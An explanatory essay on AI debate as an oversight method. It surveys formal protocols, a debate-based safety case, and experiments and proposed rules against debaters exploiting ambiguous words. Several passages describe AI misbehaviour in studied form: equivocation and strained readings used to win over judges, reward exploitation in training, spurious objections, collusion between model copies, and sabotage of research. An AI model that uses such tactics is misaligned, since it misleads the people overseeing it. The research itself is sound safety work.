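Without debaters, H can answer only what it can work out alone. If Alice may offer a move, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with a Sudoku puzzle. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins when she has a move that leaves H on her side whatever Bob says. Each further turn adds another "there is a move" (∃) or "for every reply" (∀), so Alice can win on question q if

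∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = true.

Computer scientists already knew that every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, has this form for some H. This implies the theorem that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

The proof uses a judge, H, chosen to suit the problem, whereas developers have to work with the judges they can get. With a different H, the same game solves a different problem, and the "correct" answer is whatever follows from H's judgment of the final small claim.

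In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate, for example, Alice states how many primes there are up to some number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about one of the halves, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this until one number remains, and H checks whether it is prime.

Now suppose H counts 1 as a prime, as some mathematicians did into the twentieth century. By the modern definition there are eight primes up to 20, but if Alice says eight, she now loses. Bob keeps choosing the part of the range that contains 1, and H rules against her when they reach it. If she says nine, she can always win. Every step of the proof still holds, but the winning answer is now the number of integers in the range that H accepts as prime.

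Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They suggest that a judge above some threshold of skill no longer limits what debate can achieve, and they leave the question of whether people are above that threshold to experiments.

They also hope that judges can sometimes rule on words they don't understand. In their example from category theory, a branch of mathematics, the debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. But this works only if each term keeps one meaning throughout. An argument that shifts a term's meaning also looks valid in form, so it would pass the same check.

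### Human judgment as a random source

The 2018 theorem assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption in doubly-efficient debate. Their honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. But the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could have checked step by step.

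Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict its answers from what they learned in training, while the judge gets them by asking real people. Because people disagree, the model assigns each question a fixed probability of a yes and treats every answer as an independent random draw.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students, which must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. One debater excludes a study and puts the probability that a person would call it clearly flawed at 3/4. If the other debater objects, human raters judge whether the study is clearly flawed, and the first debater wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4. The raters' answers settle the dispute, whether or not the study is really flawed. If half the raters count a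 small sample as a clear flaw, the correct probability for a study with a small sample is 1/2.

The model can therefore represent an ambiguous word as a question on which people split. But the theorem covers only procedures that would return the same verdict more than two-thirds of the time. If the verdict depends on one word and the raters divide evenly between its readings, neither side has a guarantee. If four-fifths of them adopt a strained reading, the theorem applies and favours the debater who defends the strained answer.

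Assuming that the answers are independent departs further from how people read. In the earlier equivocation about the library's checkout desk, the first step is true only if "books" means titles, and the second only if it means loans. A rater who sticks to one reading will reject one of the steps. But if half the raters hold each reading and each step's answer is drawn from them independently at random, the equivocation passes a quarter of the time.

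The proof also assumes a limit on how much the verdict can depend on small changes in people's answers. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the verdict's probability must change by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, that number is about 20 million even when K is 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote their main theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. This guards against mathematical mistakes, but it can't test the theorem's assumptions about people. The researchers expect real human judgment to be flawed, and they leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that gets some questions wrong.

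### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the mistake. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. They continue until a person judges a small claim.

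Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so the obfuscation helps her little.

Bob can make an honest Alice's conclusion look doubtful by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim. Her guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that for some constant ρ, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a claim needs support from a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. ρ rises to 99 if the claim needs all of 99 studies to be right, because a single error would overturn it.

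If Alice can find stable arguments for the right answers, at equilibrium she answers correctly on almost all questions. This is an average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong. If she can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when her claim is true.

The original version of the proof defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found that this caused an error in the main theorem, so the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

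Stability limits only the effect of small changes in probability, and a new reading of an ambiguous word can turn a subclaim from certainly true to certainly false. Then ε is 1 and the bound ρε is at least 1, which rules nothing out. A majority of many studies offers some protection if the ambiguous word appears in only a few subclaims, but if every subclaim is about "learning", a new reading of that word could change them all together.

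### The instance-optimal protocol

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

If Alice says that two-thirds of studies support her when most don't, at least a quarter of the studies she cites don't support her. Bob therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false subclaim at random. Over three levels of this kind, his chance of catching her is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64, so he would have a 99% chance of catching her at least once in about 290 runs. With 99 studies at each level, checking every branch would take 99³ judgments, or nearly a million.

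This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking for answers can do substantially better. A better protocol might have to use the "code" of human judgment, as some theorems use the code of algorithms, but Li and colleagues consider that implausible.

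The formal proofs rest on two explicit assumptions about truth. At the last level, the true answer to a claim is the answer the judge gives. At every other level, the correct answers to the subclaims must lead to the correct answer to the claim above them.

A judge who always uses the same strained reading satisfies both assumptions, but one who changes readings between levels violates the second, and the guarantee no longer holds. Every subclaim can then pass even though the claim they support is false, leaving Bob no subclaim he can successfully challenge.

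### A question with three subclaims

Suppose the town library from earlier applies for a grant. It qualifies if it opens at least 40 hours a week, employs a trained librarian, and lent more books this year than last. It meets the first two conditions but, as before, loans fell while the number of different titles rose. On the ordinary reading of "more books", the library doesn't qualify.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, if Alice says the library qualifies, she must say that all three subclaims are true. They matter equally, so Bob picks each with probability 1/3. If Alice says the library doesn't qualify, she marks the third subclaim as false. Bob always picks that one, because it is the only answer that could change the result.

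| Alice's answer | Judge reads "books" as loans | Judge reads "books" as titles |
|---|---|---|
| The library qualifies | Loses one run in three | Never loses |
| The library doesn't qualify | Never loses | Always loses |

Twelve runs expose the wrong answer with more than 99% probability if the judge has loans in mind, but the ordinary answer loses every time if the judge has titles in mind. The protocol works as designed in both cases, since the verdict about the grant follows the judge's reading of one word.

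The other protocols do the same. In the 2018 game, Bob can dispute the third subclaim, and the judge's reading settles the dispute. In doubly-efficient debate, the verdict follows any reading that more than two-thirds of the raters share.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob might know the loan figures and give the third subclaim a 10% chance of being true. If the judge reads "books" as titles, Alice can say that 10% is too low and gain 0.9 from Bob in the last round. Training would teach Bob to base his estimates on the reading he expects from the judge instead of the ordinary one. None of the proofs limits how often judges adopt a strained reading (p in the earlier formula).

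### A safety case and its gaps

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do AI research in an offline data centre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results, so the company trains it through debate and keeps training it while it works.

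The argument has four parts. Training must bring the agent close to an equilibrium, the agent must be correct almost all the time at that equilibrium, its error rate must stay low in use, and the remaining errors must be too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The second part depends on what Buhl and colleagues call good human input, which means that people, or a model that imitates them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the claims that reach them. Buhl and colleagues treat debate as a shortcut to the result of an imaginary process that explores every argument and asks a judge about every final claim. If judges systematically misread those claims, the full process gives wrong answers too.

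They list equivocation as a separate threat. A debater might define a term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final claim might not notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate, their main example, does not. They hope future protocols will combine the two.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to establish. Trial debates in mathematics could measure how often judges err, but the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. It is also unclear how low the error rate must be. They had no evidence that small changes in probability would leave the conclusions intact, and no reliable way to tell whether a model was avoiding strategies that training would reward. They conclude that the argument is "not that strong with current techniques".

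The proposal restricts the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding value judgments, to make human errors less likely. This removes many, but not all, disputes over definitions. One suggested check is whether a paper is "informative relative to the original question", and careful judges could disagree about what counts as informative.

Random errors may not cancel out during training, although Buhl and colleagues expect them to. In the formal model of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), noise in the judge's feedback makes learning through debate brittle and may reduce accuracy disproportionately. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that even a correct verdict doesn't control how debaters frame the true evidence for it.

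### When training misses the equilibrium

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but instead of learning to reason truthfully, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful.

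Guan and Hou conclude that a good equilibrium may exist even if gradient-based training, the standard way to train such models, can't reliably reach it. This is compatible with the theorem, which describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that any particular training method will find it. Their study came out a month before the corrected proof, but a better definition of stability probably wouldn't solve a training problem.

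The result also doesn't mean that debate training fails in general, since Kenton and colleagues improved their proposers' accuracy with a much simpler game. Li and colleagues expect their own protocol to be easier to train than prover-estimator debate, because neither side's best strategy depends on what the other does.

### Do the proofs miss the problem?

A sceptic could say the proofs leave out the only part that matters for definitional maneuvering. In the library case, both sides accept the figures and disagree about what the question means. A theorem that defines truth as the judge's answer can't show that the judge understood the question.

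A defender of the proofs could reply that they narrow down the many possible causes of a wrong verdict on a thousand-page argument. If the debaters play well and the other conditions hold, the cause must be the judge's answer to a short claim or a change of meaning between claims. Researchers can test for both. For example, they can show judges short claims that have one agreed reading, without the surrounding debate, and count the misreadings.

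This is a good reason to value the proofs, but an average rate of misreading would make debate look safer than it is, because debaters influence which claims reach the judge. Suppose judges misread 1% of short claims, and a debater with a wrong answer can split the question in 100 ways, each of which depends on a different claim. If the misreadings are independent, the chance that judges would misread at least one of those claims is

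1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A realistic test would therefore let trained debaters search for claims that judges misread.

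## Reforms to AI debate and how far debating rules transfer

In May 2026, a former American policy debater suggested on an online forum that AI debate should borrow more rules from competitive debate. Two AI debate researchers, both former champions or highly ranked debaters, replied that human debate formats are more useful as a warning than as a model.

### The case for borrowing rules

Competitive debaters have spent decades looking for ways to win, and organisers have adjusted the rules in response. In one of the 2026 mathematics experiments, the critic agreed with a correct solution and then attacked it in the final speech. Policy debate already has a rule against this. Each debater gives a constructive speech and later a rebuttal, and only the constructive speech may contain new arguments, so judges should ignore an attack that first appears in the last speech. The speaking order also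 flips before the rebuttals, so the affirmative speaks first and last, which helps offset its burden of proof.

The former debater also suggested rerunning AI debates with the sides swapped, which would help show whether an answer won on its merits or because its defender argued better. People have tried to get around debating rules for years, so the weaknesses of those rules are well known, whereas researchers who invent a new rule have to discover its weaknesses themselves.

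### The case against

The researchers replied that the most competitive formats have deteriorated the most. One said that parliamentary debaters talk very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it. The other said that the most competitive American formats have few fixed rules left beyond the two sides, the speech times and the resolution, and that teams often don't debate the resolution. A model trained on many thousands of debates could find the same loopholes sooner.

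They also pointed out that AI debate has a different purpose from human debate. A human team presents its whole case, whereas AI debaters are supposed to explore an argument too large for anyone to present. If a claim rests on two smaller claims, each of those on two more, and so on for 20 levels, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, claims at the bottom. A policy debater speaking at 300 words a minute gets through only 2,700 words in a nine-minute speech. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), even an AI may be unable to write out its reasoning in a form that people could check. The debaters instead use the AI's own shorter reasoning as a guide and follow one path down through the claims.

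Requiring each side to set out its full case at the start would therefore limit debate to a class of problems called MA. These are problems with a proof short enough for a judge to check in a reasonable time, with the help of random choices. In a comment on Barnes and Christiano's 2020 update, Barnes accepted this limit but thought that practical AI debates would probably look much like that anyway.

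The size of the tree is a good reason to reject rules that require complete speeches. It is a weaker reason to reject rules about meaning, because even if a debate covers only 20 claims out of a million, "books" must mean the same thing in the first claim and the last. The former policy debater eventually conceded that there might be little more to learn from human formats. But several reforms that researchers are now considering resemble debating rules, and each has to be judged by how it would affect a model trained to win.

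### Defining terms before anyone has a side

In parliamentary debate, the speaker who defines the motion already knows which side to defend. Suppose a slanted definition raises one side's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. A speaker on that side gains 20 points by using it. A speaker who will be assigned a side by coin toss gains nothing, since

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

Fixing definitions before assigning sides removes the reason to slant them, but it doesn't give debaters a reason to get them right, because their chance of winning is 50% whether the definition is slanted or accurate. It also does little when debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 game, because a debater could pick a convenient definition and then the answer that suits it. Someone with no stake in the result would have to write the definitions.

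The question-definer that Barnes and Christiano added to the physics debates comes closest to this. The definer could read other puzzles from the same book to learn which simplifications were usual, but answered questions during the debate instead of settling everything beforehand. Barnes and Christiano expected some ambiguity to remain even after a long written explanation of the question. They didn't report a comparison of debates with and without a question-definer, so there is no measure of how much the role helped.

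Defining words in advance would stop debaters from redefining them, but it would also encourage debaters to look for undefined words, including those used in the definitions. If "books lent" means "the number of times the library lent an item", a debater can ask whether renewing a loan counts as lending the item again. A neutral definer who stays available during the debate could answer that, as long as the debaters can't use their questions to reveal which answer they want.

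### Separate verdicts for each reading

The judge could give a verdict on each reading instead of choosing one. In the library example, loans fell but the number of different titles rose. Suppose the judge gets the answer right 90% of the time once the reading is fixed.

When the judge gives a single verdict, a debater who answers yes needs the judge to think of titles. If the judge does so 60% of the time, the debater's expected reward under the earlier formula is 0.58, so the debater gains from redefinition.

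Now let the debaters answer separately for loans and for titles. An honest debater says no for loans and yes for titles. The redefiner says yes for both. They agree about titles, so they split that part of the reward, and the redefiner wins the dispute about loans only 10% of the time. If the verdict on loans carries a weight of w, the redefiner expects

0.1w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 − 0.4w.

Two honest debaters would each expect 0.5, so redefinition loses whenever the ordinary reading has any weight. It would no longer matter which reading the judge finds more natural. Equivocation would also fail, because it never works on a single fixed reading.

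The result depends on letting debaters give different answers to different readings. Many experiments assign one debater to yes and the other to no. If they must keep to those sides on every reading, the redefiner wins the verdict on titles 90% of the time and can profit by proposing more readings:

| Rules | Redefiner's expected reward |
|---|---|
| One verdict, with the judge thinking of titles 60% of the time | 0.58 |
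| Two verdicts of equal weight, debaters answer each reading freely | 0.30 |
| Two verdicts of equal weight, one debater always says yes and the other no | 0.50 |
| The same fixed sides, plus a third reading that counts editions and also favours yes | 0.63 |
| Fixed sides and two readings, with 90% of the weight on loans | 0.18 |

In the fourth row, the debater has shifted the dispute from one word to which readings belong on the list. The person who asked the question could prevent this by setting the weights before seeing any answers, but may not know which reading they meant. When debaters answer freely, extra readings can't make redefinition advantageous, but they do reduce the penalty for it. If loans carry only 1% of the weight, a debater who redefines the word loses just 0.004.

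No published experiment has tried giving a separate verdict for each reading of a claim. Barnes and Christiano had a related rule for uncertain facts, which let a debater say that claim B is unlikely if claim A is true. Answers of the form "if 'books' means titles, then yes" would extend that rule from facts to meanings.

Their work also suggests how to score such answers when debaters are unsure. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano used a scoring rule that heavily punishes confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic score, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 relative to the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating loses about 0.09 on average.

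Judging each meaning of a claim separately takes more work. The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" had four independent ambiguities, so it would need 16 verdicts. Some questions also need a single answer. A reader of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues observed that people can stop arguing about a vague word such as "right" and still have to choose between two actions.

### Dealing with surprises in the last speech

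A ban on new arguments in final speeches would stop a debater from introducing a strained reading when the opponent can't answer. Nobody has published a comparison of AI debate training with and without this ban.

Human debaters respond to the ban by putting all their arguments into the early speeches. In high-school policy debate, the negative's last constructive speech and first rebuttal run back to back for 13 minutes, and the affirmative then has five minutes to reply. Teams also argue about what counts as new, as Emory did in the 2001 final. A weak AI judge might find that hard to decide, and a strict one would have to ignore a real error that the critic noticed late. One researcher in the 2026 exchange proposed allowing a late argument only if it answers something the opponent has just introduced. In a debate that follows a path down a tree, speakers would also have to address the current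 claim instead of returning to an earlier one.

Simultaneous closing statements remove the advantage of replying last. But unless new arguments are banned at that stage, both sides have a reason to save a surprise for the end, and the judge then has two unanswered arguments instead of one. The judge also still has to read one statement before the other. Elasky and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously, but the judge always read the critic second, so any benefit from being read last went to the critic. Their experiment can't show what effect simultaneous speeches have, because it had no version in which debaters took turns.

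Recursion payments instead let debaters give up a small part of their score to continue the debate. Under the rule that Barnes and Christiano adopted, both debaters state at the end of each round whether they will do so. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater picks which claim to examine next. If both will, one of them is chosen at random to pick.

The rule is meant to stop looping, where a dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can settle. With a penalty of 0.05 each time, ten such returns would add up to 0.5. The rule also helps against late redefinition. If a surprise reading cuts the honest debater's chance of winning to 35%, and another round would restore it to 80%, that round is worth far more than the 0.05 penalty.

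However, a quibble that lowers the honest debater's chance of winning by only four percentage points isn't worth paying 0.05 to answer, so a model could learn to make many small quibbles. A lower price would make more of them worth answering, but it would also make looping cheaper. When both debaters want to continue, a dishonest debater who always pays will also choose the next claim about half the time, and can use those rounds to move towards the vaguest wording. Barnes and Christiano give no results for the payments alone.

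### Making bad objections costly

Critics learned to complain about wording and missing proof because a complaint that won a few votes earned more than admitting that a solution was correct. Barnes and colleagues had noticed the same incentive in 2019. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising even a weak objection if it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding.

A penalty would change this. Suppose a critic's reward is its share of the judge's votes, minus 0.5 if the judge rules the objection spurious:

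| Objection | Share of votes | Chance that the judge calls it spurious | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False complaint about wording | 0.20 | 50% | −0.05 |
| Obvious real error | 0.80 | 10% | 0.75 |
| Subtle real error | 0.25 | 60% | −0.05 |

In these invented figures, the penalty stops the critic from making the false complaint, but also from reporting the subtle error. The same judge who can't follow an objection decides whether to punish it. A proposer would learn to call every objection spurious, much as some DeepMind proposers accused their critics of misconduct.

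Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), propose letting the critic agree with the proposer. When they disagree, one wins and the other loses. When they agree, both receive nothing if their answer is correct and lose reward if it is wrong. A complaint is therefore worthwhile for the critic only if it will probably win. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a complaint with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.6 on average, while agreeing with a correct answer is worth 0.

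This would remove most of the reward for nitpicking, but it invites collusion. Two copies of a model could agree on any error that the judge would miss, and outside an experiment there is no answer key to check their shared answer against. One reader objected that letting the critic agree turns adversarial debate into assisted grading, and that safety research needs to test the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and plan to train models under both kinds of reward. Until they do, Guan and Hou's results are a reason for caution about any fix that relies on the reward alone, because their models exploited a game with carefully matched rewards.

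### Do longer debates resist judge hacking?

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment tested longer debates by selecting from a large pool of outputs. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

The researchers then imitated training with a method called best-of-n. Draw n items at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keep the one that scores best. An item ranked r from the bottom survives with probability

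(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n for solutions simulates a proposer trained harder to please the judge. Raising it for critiques, with the ranking reversed, simulates a more damaging critic.

A rebuttal raised accuracy further on coding problems, where a critique had already stopped the hacking of the judge, and it also helped on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Giving the proposer as much extra thinking as the speeches would have used did less for accuracy on both tasks, so the benefit didn't come only from longer reasoning.

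Formal proofs in the language Lean were an exception. The rebuttal made proposers better at persuading the judge but less accurate, and extra thinking helped more than debate did. A longer debate gives the honest side another chance to correct an error, but a wrong proposer can also use the extra time to explain the error away.

One coding debate shows why a specific objection is so effective. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. One critique tested it on a centre joined to two points and calculated 6 steps, which matched the formula. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique said the true figure was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true figure is 5, because a random walk from the centre reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more on average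 to reach the other. The second critique was therefore right that the formula fails, but the judge, which answered in one word without any working, was evidently convinced by an incorrect number.

Bad objections could also hurt a critic. The critics had no private space to think, so some listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. The researchers found that the judge had become suspicious by then. If trained judges behaved the same way, a critic would have some reason to avoid spurious objections even without a formal penalty.

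A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except in coding debates with a rebuttal. Averaging might also help against definitional moves, since a quibble in one critique out of ten would change the average only slightly.

These tests use best-of-n, which selects among answers to one question at a time and so can't produce a habit that carries over to other questions. They would therefore miss a debater learning to complain about undefined terms whatever the question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that full training might favour tricks of this kind.

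### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had checked the answer for itself. The checking rates below cover only correct verdicts:

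| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

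Debate helped in the first three pairs, although a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. In those pairs, the critic was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was when shown only the answer. The judge also treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. Because both conditions were missing in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

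The judges that benefited may have checked less overall than the table suggests, because its checking rates leave out incorrect verdicts. In later figures from Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen pair's judge classified 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The questions that fooled the critic were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's claims without checking them, despite instructions to verify everything.

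The same update added mathematics, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after full mathematics debates and 0.682 after consultancies, but 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. Debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided speech, but it did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

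Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the pairs where debate helped, which seems to conflict with the results from Arcadia Alignment. But the two studies gave their critics different instructions. Arcadia Alignment told critics to attack every solution and never concede, so a proposer with a correct solution always had a false criticism to answer, while critics in the other study could agree with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues likewise found rebuttals useful when a critic was misleading a weak judge. Rebuttals are probably worth including when the critic has a reason to mislead.

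For definitional moves, both conditions are harder to meet. A judge can check a claim about code by running through an example, but to check a claim like "the question means titles", it would have to ask the questioner, consult a definition fixed in advance, or look at how people use the word. And researchers can't say that a critic classifies answers better than the judge until somebody has decided which reading counts. Developers could test this before relying on debate, using ambiguous questions whose ordinary meaning a separate group of people has already agreed on.

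### Matching remedies to moves

Several of these remedies work against one move and do little about the others:

| Move | Most direct remedies | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the question with a strained reading | Advance definitions, separate verdicts, definitional challenges | A word that nobody thought to define |
| Switching between two readings | Cross-examination, separate verdicts | More readings than the debate has room to settle |
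| Introducing a reading in the last speech | Ban on new arguments, recursion payments | Quibbles too small to be worth a payment |
| Objecting to harmless wording or missing proof | Penalties, a critic free to agree | An objection that the judge believes |
| Burying the opponent in objections | Word limits | Short objections that need long answers |
| Framing true facts misleadingly | Meta-debate questions, "even if" cases | A frame that the judge finds natural |
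| Exploiting one judge's misreading | Diverse juries | A misreading that every juror shares |

The remedies can also interfere with each other. Word limits leave less room to explain an opponent's change of meaning, and a penalty for spurious objections discourages critics from challenging a doubtful definition. A ban on new arguments conflicts with recursion payments if a debater needs a new argument in the extra round to answer a new reading. Advance definitions and separate verdicts combine more easily, because a neutral definer can settle the clear readings in advance and the judge can rule on each of the others separately.
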